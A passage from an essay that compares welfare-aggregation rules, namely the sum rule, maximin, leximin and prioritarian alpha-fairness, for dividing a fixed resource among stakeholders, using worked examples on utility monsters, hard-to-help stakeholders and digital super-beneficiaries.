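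The second explanation is less reassuring for a designer who has yet to choose a rule. If benefits do matter more to the worse off, the sum rule leaves out something important, and Nozick's case is evidence of it. Chappell's case can't settle whether they do, because the suffering being has both the lowest level and the largest gain. But suppose the resources eventually end its suffering and it still gains more than anyone else from each further unit. The sum rule would go on giving it everything, and from then on it would be Nozick's monster. (Extra weight for the worse off has its own danger, since someone in a bad enough state could claim everything for the slightest relief.)

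Some people resist giving everything to one person even when that person is the worst off. In a case that Chappell credits to a referee, one individual has a welfare of −220 and nine others have −200. Ten units can be distributed, each relieving two points of suffering for the first individual or one point for any of the others. Giving everyone one unit leaves the first individual at −218 and the others at −199, a total improvement of 11. Giving all ten to the first individual brings everyone to −200, an improvement of 20. Chappell favours the second option and asks why equal treatment would be fair when needs are unequal. This is hardly capture, because each of the nine ends up only one point lower than with an equal share.

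### People who live longer

A longer life can also make someone gain more from resources. Suppose that everyone gets the same welfare from a given amount of resources per year, with diminishing returns, and that a lifetime's welfare is the sum over its years. If two people have the same total resources and one lives K times as long, that person has less for each year and so gains more from an extra unit. Under the sum rule, everyone gets the same amount per year of life, so the longer-lived person gets K times as much in total.

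If the tenth stakeholder lives twice as long as the others, the tenth gets about 18 of the 100 units and the others get about 9 each. The others would fall to 1 unit each, 10% of an equal share, only if the tenth lived 91 times as long as they did. Human lifespans don't differ nearly that much. If half of a population lived to 60 and the other half to 84, the shorter-lived half would still get 83% of an equal share. This isn't capture, though some people will object to taking anything from those who die young to give to those who don't. The effect would be smaller still if Chappell is right that later years add less to a life.

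If one being lived a thousand times as long as each of the other nine, those nine would get about 0.1 units each. No human could live that long, but a conscious computer program might experience a thousand years in one year.

### Digital super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that beings like Nozick's monster could come to exist. They assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, because they consider "utility monster" pejorative. They distinguish it from a "super-patient", whose interests would count for more because it had a higher moral status.

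They list nine routes to superhuman welfare. Three follow from running a mind on a computer:

- **Reproduction:** software is quick and easy to copy, so digital minds could soon vastly outnumber humans.
- **Cost of living:** digital minds don't need food or housing. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would buy 120 times as much life.
- **Speed:** digital minds could think thousands of times faster than humans, and so fit thousands of years of experience into a calendar year. At lower speeds, doubling the hardware would nearly double the experience.

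Other routes depend on designing minds to have better lives. Boredom and tolerance wear down human pleasures, and engineers could leave both out of digital minds. They might also make pleasures more intense than any human can feel. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made pain stronger than pleasure because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within moments in a fire, while no single meal offers a comparable gain. An engineered mind would not need this imbalance. Digital minds could also surpass humans in knowledge, friendship or achievement, which some philosophers count as part of welfare whether or not they bring pleasure.

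If welfare consists in getting what one wants, a designer could create a mind with a wish that is very easy to satisfy, such as that someone press a certain red button at least once. Giving a mind very strong preferences is a more doubtful approach. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that variance normalisation and similar methods mostly rule it out, but object that these methods could give a thermostat as much weight as a complex mind.

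The last route is mind size. If welfare grows faster than resource use as minds get bigger, a few giant minds would produce the most welfare. If it grows more slowly, vast numbers of tiny minds would. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be something of a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

### One monster or many minds

Copying a digital mind doesn't make any single mind better at using resources. An online post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate an individual who outweighs others with a crowd that does so collectively. If a billion digital minds each gained as much from a resource as an ordinary human, they would get most of it even under equal division, so their share wouldn't count as capture. Parfit had already called a huge population with lives barely worth living another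 utility monster, one we can imagine. He thought limited resources would prevent it in practice, partly because each person uses up so much just to reach the point where life is worth living. That obstacle would be weaker for digital minds that need few resources.

It is unclear whether copies of one AI count as many stakeholders or one. In *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) describes a wealthy AI person who makes a million duplicates just before an election. If each copy has full rights, its maker gains enormous power, but if the copies have fewer rights, we may be treating them worse than they deserve. Schwitzgebel also asks whether an AI that runs at a tenth of human speed should get a tenth of the public resources. Under the sum rule, its slower experience would count as less welfare, while anyone applying an equal-shares rule would have to decide whether to count persons or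 years of experience.

Experts disagree about how important individual super-beneficiaries will be. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise. The sample probably overrepresents those who take digital minds seriously. Respondents estimated what share of all digital minds' welfare would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare, ten years after the first digital mind. The most common answer was 0%, the median 7.5% and the mean 23.1%. Sceptics doubted that anyone would have a commercial reason to build such minds, or that welfare grows in proportion to computing power. Some questioned whether "1,000 times a human's capacity" means anything. Others thought that even a few such minds could account for nearly all welfare.

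These answers are weaker evidence against Shulman and Bostrom than they may appear, because the question concerned how much welfare one mind can have, not how much that mind costs to run. A mind with a human's capacity for welfare and a thousandth of a human's running costs would be a super-beneficiary, but the question did not cover it. The same experts' median estimates suggested that digital minds together could match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one.

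### Sharing with super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom accept that, on a simple utilitarian view, humans should hand over everything to existing super-beneficiaries and perish if humans are no longer useful. They also argue that rejecting utilitarianism doesn't solve the problem. If fast-multiplying digital minds had the same right to a basic income as humans, equal payments would eventually fall below what a human needs to survive. Payments designed to give everyone equal benefits would go mostly to the minds that are cheapest to run.

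They propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. By utilitarian standards, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that humans might find it at least 90% as desirable as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world astronomically richer. The proposal depends on that growth, since a 0.01% share matches everything humanity has today only if total resources grow 10,000-fold. With a fixed budget of 100 units, nine humans would share 0.01 units, which is capture by a single stakeholder.

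Shulman and Bostrom think such an agreement would be harder to keep than to describe, since digital minds would outnumber and outpace humans. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. They also consider limits on reproduction, if we would accept similar limits for humans who could copy themselves as easily. They don't think such limits should depend merely on what a mind is made of or how it was created.

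*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, criticises the compromise as one where "AIs get the cosmos and humans get to live in a terrarium". It argues that nobody can control the future precisely enough to guarantee the human share, and that utilitarians forced to choose would probably favour the AIs. This is a serious practical objection, although Shulman and Bostrom already treat the arrangement's stability as the main difficulty.

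The essay's alternative is to weight each being's welfare by how closely connected one is to it. When gains are constant, a small change in the high-gaining tenth's weight could switch their share from everything to nothing, as with the weights in Harsanyi's theorem. Connection may not favour humans either, because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, people could have closer ties to a digital adviser or colleague than to a human stranger on the other side of the world.

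## Maximin and leximin, and the stakeholder who gains the least

As before, "utility" means welfare, measured on one scale for everyone. The sum rule gives the resource to a utility monster because its gains are large, whether it is well or badly off. Maximin and leximin rank outcomes only by people's levels of welfare, so no one gets a bigger share for being better at turning resources into welfare. Designers who worry about utility monsters therefore have a reason to consider these rules.

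### The two rules

Let uᵢ(x) be the welfare of stakeholder i in outcome x. Under maximin, the system chooses the outcome with the largest value of

min {u₁(x), u₂(x), …, uₙ(x)},

which is the level of whoever is worst off in x.

Under leximin, the system sorts the levels in each outcome from lowest to highest and compares the two lists place by place. The outcome with the higher level at the first place where the lists differ is better. If the lists are identical, the outcomes are equally good. Sen (1979) points out in *Equality of What?* that leximin compares positions rather than particular people, so the worst-off person may differ from one outcome to the other.

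Ranking outcomes in this way takes less information than adding up welfare. It requires judgments about who is better off than whom, but not about how much better off they are. The philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice made this kind of rule famous, counts this as an advantage. In *A Theory of Justice*, he observes that once we have identified the worst-off position, it doesn't matter how far below the others it is (Rawls, 1999). The drawback is that the rule can't respond to the size of gains.

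If welfare can vary continuously, leximin also cannot be written as a single quantity to maximise, because no formula can turn a list of welfare levels into one number that always ranks outcomes as leximin does. A system can still follow the rule in stages. It finds the highest attainable level for the worst-off position, discards every outcome that falls short of it, then does the same for the second-worst position, and so on.

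### What happens to the utility monster

Suppose the tenth stakeholder gains 100 units of welfare from each unit of the resource. Under maximin, all ten end up with the same welfare, because if anyone were below the rest, the system could raise the lowest level by moving some of the resource to that person. Call the common level w. Each of the nine needs w units of the resource to reach it, and the tenth needs w/100, so

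9w + w/100 = 100,

which makes w about 11.1. The tenth gets 0.11 of the 100 units. The other nine get 11.1 each, slightly more than an equal share.

Equal division would have given the tenth stakeholder 1,000 units of welfare. Under maximin, that stakeholder loses nearly all of it so that each of the others can gain 1.1 units. Total welfare is 111, far below the possible 10,000.

Maximin also stops a utility monster only if the monster isn't the worst off. A tenth stakeholder who gained a lot from each unit but started at −20,000 would receive all 100 units under maximin too.

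### The hard-to-help stakeholder

Now suppose that the tenth gains only 0.01 units of welfare from each unit. The tenth needs 100w units of the resource to reach the common level, so the equation becomes

9w + 100w = 100,

and w is about 0.92. The tenth gets 91.7 units, and the nine share the remaining 8.3. Compared with equal division, the tenth's welfare rises from 0.1 to 0.92, while that of each of the others falls from 10 to 0.92. The nine together lose 100 units of welfare for each unit that the tenth gains.

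Diminishing returns don't prevent this. If welfare is proportional to the square root of the amount of care received, maximin gives 31 of the 100 units to a stakeholder who gets half as much welfare as each of the other nine from the same amount of care. The sum rule gives the same share to a stakeholder who gets twice as much welfare as the others. This symmetry holds for larger differences too, so under maximin a stakeholder who gets a hundredth of the others' welfare from the same care receives nearly everything.

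The result is harsher if the tenth stakeholder starts out badly off. Suppose the nine start at 0 and the tenth at −50, with the same constant gains of 1 per unit for the nine and 0.01 for the tenth. The tenth remains worst off however the 100 units are divided, so maximin gives all of them to the tenth, whose level rises to −49. Equal division would have left the tenth at −49.9 and given each of the others 10 units of welfare. Maximin would also give the tenth all of a 5,000-unit budget, because that is how much it takes to bring them up to 0. These allocations would be the same with nine million other stakeholders instead of nine.

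A person has this effect only if they are both badly off and hard to help. If the low-gaining tenth person started at 50, the system would divide all 100 units among the other nine.

### Leximin and the jump at zero

Leximin differs from maximin only when the worst-off positions in two outcomes are level. This happens in the example if the tenth can't gain anything at all. The tenth then stays at 0 under every division, so maximin treats all divisions as equally good, and even permits the system to throw the resource away. Under leximin, the system moves on to the next-lowest positions and gives each of the nine 11.1 units, which seems right. But the tenth's share changes very strangely as their gain per unit approaches zero:

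| Tenth's gain per unit | Units for the tenth under leximin | Welfare of each of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 52.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 91.7 | 0.92 |
| 0.001 | 99.1 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 11.1 |

The less the tenth stakeholder benefits from the resource, the more of it they receive, until they don't benefit at all and receive nothing. This jump occurs because leximin gives absolute priority to the lower position. Any improvement there, whether a millionth or a million, outweighs any losses higher up, as long as nobody drops below the improved level, so the priority disappears only when the gain is exactly zero.

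Sen describes this as a lack of concern with "how much" questions. Leximin ranks levels of 3 and 2 for two people above 4 and 1, and also above 10 and 1, although the better-off person gives up seven times as much in the second case. He adds that the rule ignores "how many" questions, since it doesn't matter whether one person or a billion people make the sacrifice. Giving a worse-off person priority over one better-off person but not over several doesn't fix this second fault, because Sen reports a proof that, under standard conditions on rankings, this weaker priority already implies full leximin. The example suggests why, since a system that takes the resource from one of the nine at a time, always for the tenth's benefit, will eventually have taken it from all of them.

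In practice, the sensible result in the last row of the table would almost never apply. Suppose there is a 99% chance that care does nothing for the tenth and a 1% chance that it yields 0.01 units of welfare per unit. The expected gain is 0.0001 per unit, and a system that applied leximin to expected welfare would give the tenth 99.9 of the 100 units. Designers would have to be certain that someone was beyond help before the others got their share. (Training methods that concentrate on the group a model serves worst can run into the same difficulty when that group's results barely improve.)

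Treating very small differences as ties doesn't work well either. Suppose the system treats levels less than 0.5 apart as equal, and two people would have levels of 1 and 2 in outcome A, 0.6 and 3 in outcome B, and 0.2 and 4 in outcome C. B beats A because their lowest levels count as tied and B's higher level is greater. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because its lowest level is 0.8 higher, so the ranking is circular. Rounding every level to the nearest whole number would avoid this, but the system might then use almost all its resources to move one person from 0.49 to 0.5.

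### Harsanyi's and Arrow's cases

Economists raised this problem soon after Rawls published his theory in 1971. Kenneth Arrow observed that under maximin, any benefit to the worst-off person, however small, outweighs any loss to someone better off, as long as the loser doesn't end up even lower. His *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973) gives the example of medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, and cost so much that they reduce everyone else to poverty. Such procedures could easily exist, and maximin would seem to require them.

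Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, adds three cases:

- **The antibiotic:** Two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough of the drug for one. The first is otherwise healthy. The second has terminal cancer and would live for only a few more months. Harsanyi argues that Rawls's principle would give the drug to the second patient, as the less fortunate of the two.
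- **The surplus:** Two people have all they need materially, and some resources are left over that can't be split. They could pay for advanced mathematics lessons for someone with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or for training that might teach someone with a severe intellectual disability to tie their shoelaces. Harsanyi thinks the principle requires the training.
- **The costly treatment:** One member of a large society has a severe intellectual disability, and an extremely expensive treatment would improve this person's condition very slightly. Society can afford it only by denying higher education to some of its most brilliant members. Harsanyi argues that the principle requires the treatment, however many people lose their education.

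The antibiotic case is less damaging than Harsanyi suggests. Whoever goes without the drug dies of pneumonia. The rules compare positions regardless of who occupies them, so if only future welfare counts, the worst-off position is equally bad under either choice. Leximin then favours treating the otherwise healthy patient, who would live for many years, over the cancer patient, who would live for a few months. To get Harsanyi's answer, we have to count whole lives and suppose that the cancer patient's life has been worse so far.

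The other two cases do match that of the hard-to-help stakeholder. The person with the disability is the worst off whatever society does, and can gain a little. Harsanyi assumes without argument that such a disability makes someone the worst off. Sen points out that a person with a disability may have as much utility as anyone else, perhaps because of a cheerful temperament or modest hopes. But Harsanyi's argument only requires that the worst-off person gain very little from a large expense, and Arrow's patients would work equally well as an example.

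Harsanyi draws a much broader conclusion, that utilitarianism gives acceptable answers wherever the two approaches differ. The utility monster and disability are both reasons to doubt this. In an example from Sen, a disabled person gets half as much utility from any given income as someone else does. If utility rises with the square root of income and the two have 100 units to share, the sum rule gives the disabled person 20 and the other person 80. The disabled person then has less income, as well as getting less utility from any given income. Maximin reverses the shares, to 80 and 20, and makes the two equally well off. Many people would find that more acceptable, and the non-disabled person still keeps 63% of the welfare that an equal share would have brought. Maximin's results become hard to accept only when the differences in gain are much larger.

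### Measuring resources instead of welfare

Rawls's difference principle requires that social and economic inequalities benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. It applies only after a society has secured equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. It measures advantage by primary goods rather than welfare. Primary goods are things people want whatever else they want, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth.

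In the ten-stakeholder example, this means comparing how much of the resource people hold, instead of what it does for them. Everyone then counts as gaining one unit per unit received, so maximin gives everyone 10 units in both versions. Neither the utility monster nor the hard-to-help stakeholder can capture the rule, because the measure leaves out what set them apart from the other nine. Sen grants that this has an attraction, since Rawls holds people responsible for their own tastes, whereas a rule based on utility would give extra income to people who need champagne and caviar to reach the level that others reach with a sandwich and beer.

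Sen objects that the same measure takes no account of disability. The disabled person in his example gets less than half of the income under the sum rule and more than half under leximin. Under the difference principle, the disability does not affect the person's share. Rawls set aside such "hard cases" to begin with people whose needs are in the normal range, saying that hard cases can distract us by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen replies that hard cases exist and that leaving them out may guarantee the opposite mistake. He also argues that the problem affects more than a few people, since needs vary widely with health, climate, working conditions and even body size.

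Rawls later conceded part of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, he agreed that it would be unfair to use the same index of primary goods for people with serious disabilities as for everyone else. He left their care to principles of health care and special assistance, some of which he never specified. This protects the difference principle from the hard-to-help stakeholder, but another principle must then decide what that person should receive. A designer dividing nursing hours still has to make that decision, because nursing exists to respond to differences in need.

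Sen proposes measuring basic capabilities, meaning what people are able to do, such as move about or feed themselves. This measure would reflect the disability. But if a designer combined it with maximin, the original problem would return, because some people would need enormous resources to gain very little capability.

### Limiting the rule to basic institutions

Rawls also limited the scope of the difference principle. He considered the objection that it seems extraordinary for the justice of a billion-dollar gain to the better off to depend on whether the worst off gain or lose a penny. He compared this to a choice between two gambles, one that pays 0 or n and another that pays 1/n or 1. Maximin always selects the second because its worst payoff, 1/n, is more than 0, but Rawls accepted that this choice becomes irrational once n is large enough. If n is one million, it means giving up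 a chance of a million to guarantee at least a millionth.

Rawls answers that the difference principle isn't meant for such abstract possibilities. It applies to the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions. He thinks that in a society with equal liberties, open careers and competitive markets, the better off can't gain enormous amounts while the prospects of the worst off barely change. Higher rewards cover the cost of training and encourage better work, so they tend to benefit everyone.

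Arrow thinks this factual claim is clearly false. For example, cutting both welfare payments and taxes on high incomes helps the rich at the expense of the poor. He adds that if everyone's satisfaction rose and fell together, maximin and the sum rule would lead to the same policies, and Rawls would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

In a reply to critics, Rawls called maximin a "macro not a micro principle" that doesn't tell doctors how to treat patients. Harsanyi responded that his cases have nothing to do with scale. A country must also decide whether to direct scarce medical staff to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and its decision affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked at what number of people moral principles are supposed to change.

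Harsanyi is right that numbers alone can't matter, but Rawls has a better reason for the restriction. He separates the justice of institutions from what he calls allocative justice, the division of a given stock of goods among particular people with known needs. In such cases, the recipients did not produce the goods together and have no prior claims on them. Rawls thinks it natural to divide these goods according to need, or even to maximize total satisfaction.

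The ten-stakeholder example fits this description. Rawls's argument therefore doesn't support an AI system that divides a fixed budget by maximin, and his remarks on allocation even lend some support to the sum rule. A system that sets the terms of a whole economy or health service would be closer to what he had in mind. But Harsanyi's example of medical staff arises at that level too, so restricting maximin to such systems only partly solves the problem.

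### Totalling benefits within a group

A different reply is that critics have misread who the "least advantaged" are. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, point out that Rawls meant a group rather than the single worst-off individual. The group might be everyone with the income of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone below half the median income. On this reading, society should total or average the benefits within the group and give the result priority over benefits to anyone outside it, so one hard-to-help member would count as only one among many.

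Tungodden and Vallentyne show that this is difficult to do consistently. Suppose the least advantaged group is everyone below the average. Three people have benefits of 1, 2 and 12 in one outcome, where the average is 5, and 1, 3 and 5 in another, where the average is 3. If we add up everyone's benefits but ignore anything above the average, the first outcome scores 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 and the second scores 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. The first scores higher even though the second is better for the middle person, who is among the least advantaged in the first outcome, and no worse for the person at the bottom. This happens because the richest person's high level in the first outcome raises the average, which changes how much welfare counts.

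They prove that the difficulty is general. Suppose the cutoff is a percentage (at most 100%) of the average or median, and the ranking has no cycles. The rule is then very close to maximin, because it can't favour an outcome in which the worst-off person has less, as long as that person belongs to the group.

One kind of relative cutoff is an exception. Designers can set the cutoff a fixed margin above the worst-off person's level and count everyone's welfare only up to it. With a margin of 5, levels of 1, 5 and 10 score 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, and levels of 2, 2 and 10 score 2 + 2 + 7 = 11. The first outcome wins even though its worst-off person is at level 1 rather than 2.

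Applied to the low-gaining tenth stakeholder, this rule gives very different results depending on the margin:

| Margin | Units for the tenth | Tenth's welfare | Welfare of each of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (maximin) | 91.7 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 83.5 | 0.83 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 50.5 | 0.50 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 0.09 | 10.1 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 11.1 |

With a wide margin, all ten belong to the least advantaged group, and within that group the rule works like the sum rule. The resource goes first to those who gain most from it, and the tenth gets only what is left once the other nine have reached the cutoff. At a margin of 12 nothing is left, so a principle intended to protect the least advantaged gives nothing to the member of that group who is hardest to help.

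A narrow margin has the opposite defect. If the tenth starts at −50 and the nine at 0, a margin of less than 49 leaves the nine outside the group, and the tenth still takes all 100 units. An intermediate margin can give a reasonable compromise, but the designers would have to choose it with the particular stakeholders in mind. They would face a similar question in setting a direct limit on what one person can claim.

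### Priority as a requirement of justice

The arguments for giving absolute priority to the worst off fit this case badly. Some people will think that justice requires this priority, and that none of these replies is therefore necessary. On their view, the nine have no complaint when the tenth takes most of the budget, since they end up no lower than the tenth.

One argument for maximin comes from Rawls, who asks what principles people would agree to if they didn't know who they would be. He argues that they would protect themselves against ending up at the bottom. Harsanyi uses the same thought experiment to defend the sum rule, arguing that people who assume an equal chance of being anyone will want the highest average welfare. In the example with the low-gaining tenth, equal division gives an average of 9.01 and maximin gives 0.92. Rawls rejects the use of probabilities here, but he also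 says that this much caution makes sense only if people care little about anything above the minimum they can guarantee, and if the alternatives carry risks they could hardly accept. The example doesn't fit these conditions well, because people guaranteed 0.92 would still have good reason to want a probable 10, and an outcome of 0.1 is hardly more intolerable than one of 0.92.

In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) sharply distinguishes his principle of fair distribution from the maximin rule for choices under uncertainty, and gives reasons for the principle that don't depend on that rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he eventually based his main argument on reciprocity. People who cooperate to produce wealth should not prosper at the expense of those who gain least. They start from equal shares, and anyone who would do worse under an unequal scheme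 can object to it.

This is a strong argument against letting the rich gain from the losses of the poor, but it gives little support to maximin for dividing a fixed stock, where there is no joint product and one person can gain only if another loses. If everyone started with 10 units, the nine would be the ones to object to a scheme that cut their shares to less than one unit.

Rawls also appeals to Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. On his view, denying someone resources because others would benefit more treats that person as a means. Harsanyi answers that using a person's body or abilities for others' purposes is very different from not giving them something they had no prior right to. He adds that if refusing someone a trivial benefit did count as using them, it would be worse to refuse others something vital in order to provide it.

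Maximin can favour the more unequal of two outcomes, so a concern for equality isn't an obvious basis for it, even though the rule sometimes leaves all ten stakeholders with the same welfare. Suppose that in one outcome nine people have a welfare level of 10 and one has 1, while in another nine people have 1.1 and one has 50. Maximin favours the second outcome, which has less total welfare and is more unequal by most measures. Barrett (2018), in *Is Maximin egalitarian?*, argues that every known attempt to derive maximin from a balance of equality and efficiency fails once we require a reasonable conception of equality. He leaves open whether other grounds could support maximin.

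Even where maximin does narrow a gap, it may do so mainly by giving the better-off less. When the tenth stakeholder starts at −50, the gap between the tenth and the others is 59.9 under equal division and 49 under maximin. Only 0.9 of that 10.9 reduction comes from helping the tenth. The other 10 comes from giving the nine others less than they would have had under equal division.

People who accept absolute priority for the worst off can accept all of this without contradicting themselves. But rejecting the sum rule requires a much weaker conviction. Sen notes that it is enough to give any weight to how badly off people are, as well as to how much they would gain.

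## Rules between the sum and maximin

Someone who cares about both how badly off people are and how much they would gain needs a rule between the sum rule and maximin. The best-known such view is prioritarianism. "Utility" here still means welfare, measured on one scale for everyone. Most of these rules also need a zero point on that scale, and its position can determine who captures the objective.

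### Prioritarianism

Parfit brought the view to prominence in a 1991 lecture, using a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent of two children can move to a suburb, which would suit the healthy child, or to a city, where the other child could get treatment for a serious condition. In Parfit's numbers, the healthy child's welfare would be 25 in the suburb and 20 in the city, and the sick child's would be 9 in the suburb and 10 in the city. The sum rule selects the suburb, by 34 to 30. Nagel thought that choosing the city would be an egalitarian decision, but Parfit offered a reason for it that doesn't appeal to equality: benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. He compared this to people at high altitudes, who find it harder to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

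The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines prioritarianism as applying a function to each person's welfare and adding up the results, where the function always rises, but more and more slowly. If the function is the square root, raising one person's welfare from 1 to 4 counts as much as raising another's from 16 to 25, because each change adds 1 to the total.

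Under any such function, moving a unit of welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if no welfare is lost and the gap between them shrinks. Economists call this the Pigou–Dalton principle. The sum rule ranks the outcomes before and after such a transfer as equally good. Adler (2013), in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, defends a version of the principle by giving each person a claim to whichever outcome is better for them. When two people have the same amount at stake, the worse-off person's claim is stronger. But the principle doesn't settle how much loss is acceptable when one person gains far more or far less than another loses, as happens in capture.

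### One number for the degree of priority

A widely used family of rules answers that question with a single number, the priority parameter γ. For any γ of 0 or more, except 1, the system maximises

W = (u₁^(1−γ) + u₂^(1−γ) + … + uₙ^(1−γ)) / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0 this formula is the sum rule, and as γ grows without limit its results approach those of maximin. At γ = 1 it would divide by zero, so the sum of the logarithms of the utilities replaces it. Maximizing that sum is the same as maximizing the Nash product, because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product.

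Engineers call the family alpha-fairness and use it to allocate network capacity. In machine learning, *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) adapts it as an objective for several AI agents that learn together. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, mention earlier work that fine-tuned language models with functions of this type.

In *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, Chen and Hooker (2021) express γ as a rate of exchange. If one person has welfare uᵢ and a better-off person has welfare uⱼ, a small gain for the first justifies a loss up to (uⱼ/uᵢ)^γ times as large for the second. When the second person has ten times the welfare of the first, this rate is 1 under the sum rule, 10 under the Nash product and 100 at γ = 2.

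Prioritarians can therefore disagree about Nagel's case. The Nash product selects the suburb, because 25 × 9 is 225 and 20 × 10 is 200. A prioritarian rule selects the city only if γ is above about 1.9.

### How efficiency affects each person's share

Suppose that each stakeholder starts at zero and gains aᵢ units of welfare from every unit of the resource, so that uᵢ = aᵢxᵢ. A small extra amount of the resource for stakeholder i then raises W at a rate of

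aᵢ × (aᵢxᵢ)^(−γ) = aᵢ^(1−γ) × xᵢ^(−γ).

At the best division this rate must be the same for everyone, since otherwise the system could raise W by moving some of the resource to the person with the higher rate. Solving for xᵢ shows that each person's share is proportional to

aᵢ^((1−γ)/γ).

Hooker's *Optimality Conditions for Distributive Justice* derives a formula of the same form for the sum rule with diminishing returns. The forms match because, for rules between the sum rule and the Nash product, giving priority to the worse off has exactly the same effect as assuming that people's gains diminish faster than they really do.

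In the ten-stakeholder example, nine people have a gain of 1. If the tenth's gain is a, the tenth receives k/(k + 9) of the resource, where k = a^((1−γ)/γ):

| γ | Share of a hard-to-help tenth (a = 0.01) | Share of a utility monster (a = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum rule) | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.11% | 91.7% |
| 1 (Nash product) | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 52.6% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 81.6% | 0.28% |
| Infinity (maximin) | 91.7% | 0.11% |

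People who use the resource efficiently get more of it when γ is below 1 and less when γ is above 1. At γ = 1 the exponent is zero, so efficiency has no effect and everyone gets 10 units. A rule well short of either extreme can still allow capture. At γ = 0.5, the utility monster gets as large a share as the hard-to-help stakeholder gets under maximin.

The nine keep at least half the welfare of an equal share in both versions only if γ is between about 0.66 and 2.1. This range narrows as stakeholders' gains diverge. If the tenth stakeholder gains a million times as much as the others, or a millionth as much, the range is 0.85 to 1.21.

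Wireless networks, for example, have to divide airtime, because devices on one channel take turns, and a device with a weak signal sends less data in each second of its turn. The standard WiFi protocol tends to equalise the devices' data rates, much as maximin would. Høiland-Jørgensen, Kazior and colleagues (2017), in *Ending the Anomaly*, tested a network with two fast devices and a slow one, whose connection ran at a twentieth of the others' speed. They calculated that the slow device used 79% of the airtime. They then gave each device a third of the airtime, the division that the Nash product selects. The total data rate rose from 18.7 to 76.4 megabits per second, partly because the fast devices could now pack more data into each transmission. The slow device's rate fell from 5.3 to 2.0. *Proportional Fairness in Multi-channel Multi-rate Wireless Networks* compares equal airtime to a "firewall"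 between users, since a slow device no longer slows the others. Whether the slow device's owner has a complaint depends on whether people are entitled to equal airtime or to equal data rates.

### When the Nash product stops giving equal shares

Equal shares under the Nash product depend on several assumptions.

**Straight-line gains.** Under the Nash product, the tenth stakeholder's efficiency also has no effect if everyone's returns diminish in the same way. If welfare rises with the square root of the amount received, everyone still gets 10 units. Shares under the other rules in the family do change. The utility monster's share at γ = 0.5 falls from 91.7% to 70.5%, but the hard-to-help stakeholder's share at γ = 2 rises from 52.6% to 70.5%, because with diminishing returns it takes even more resources to raise that person's welfare. The Nash product gives unequal shares if people's returns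 diminish differently. If the tenth has straight-line gains and the other nine follow the square root, the tenth gets 18.2 units and the others get 9.1 each.

**A zero point at everyone's starting level.** Suppose that the nine start at 0 but the hard-to-help tenth starts at a level s. Under the Nash product, what matters is the percentage by which an extra unit of the resource would raise someone's welfare, and at the best division this percentage is the same for everyone who receives anything. If each of the nine gets y units and the tenth gets x, then

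1/y = 0.01/(s + 0.01x), so y = x + 100s.

Since 9y + x = 100, this determines the shares. When the solution for x is negative, the tenth gets nothing.

| Tenth's starting level | Units for the tenth | Units for each of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 91 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 55 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 11.1 |

A tenth stakeholder who starts at −0.9 needs 90 units of the resource to reach zero. The Nash product requires everyone to end up above zero, so the system must give this stakeholder those 90 units before it divides the remaining 10 equally. The only cause of this capture is a starting level 0.9 units of welfare below zero, and few methods of measuring welfare could reliably detect such a difference.

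If the tenth starts below −1, even the whole budget can't bring them above zero, and the rule has no answer. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, note that the whole family is undefined for utilities of zero or less, and suggest adding a constant to everyone's utility if necessary. The size of the constant matters, however. If the tenth starts at −50 and the designers add 50.1 to all ten levels, the Nash product gives the tenth about 46 units. If they add 51, it gives the tenth nothing. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, count the choice of a scale with a meaningful zero among the distinctive moral choices that prioritarians have to make. (In bargaining theory, the zero point is instead what each party would get if talks failed.)

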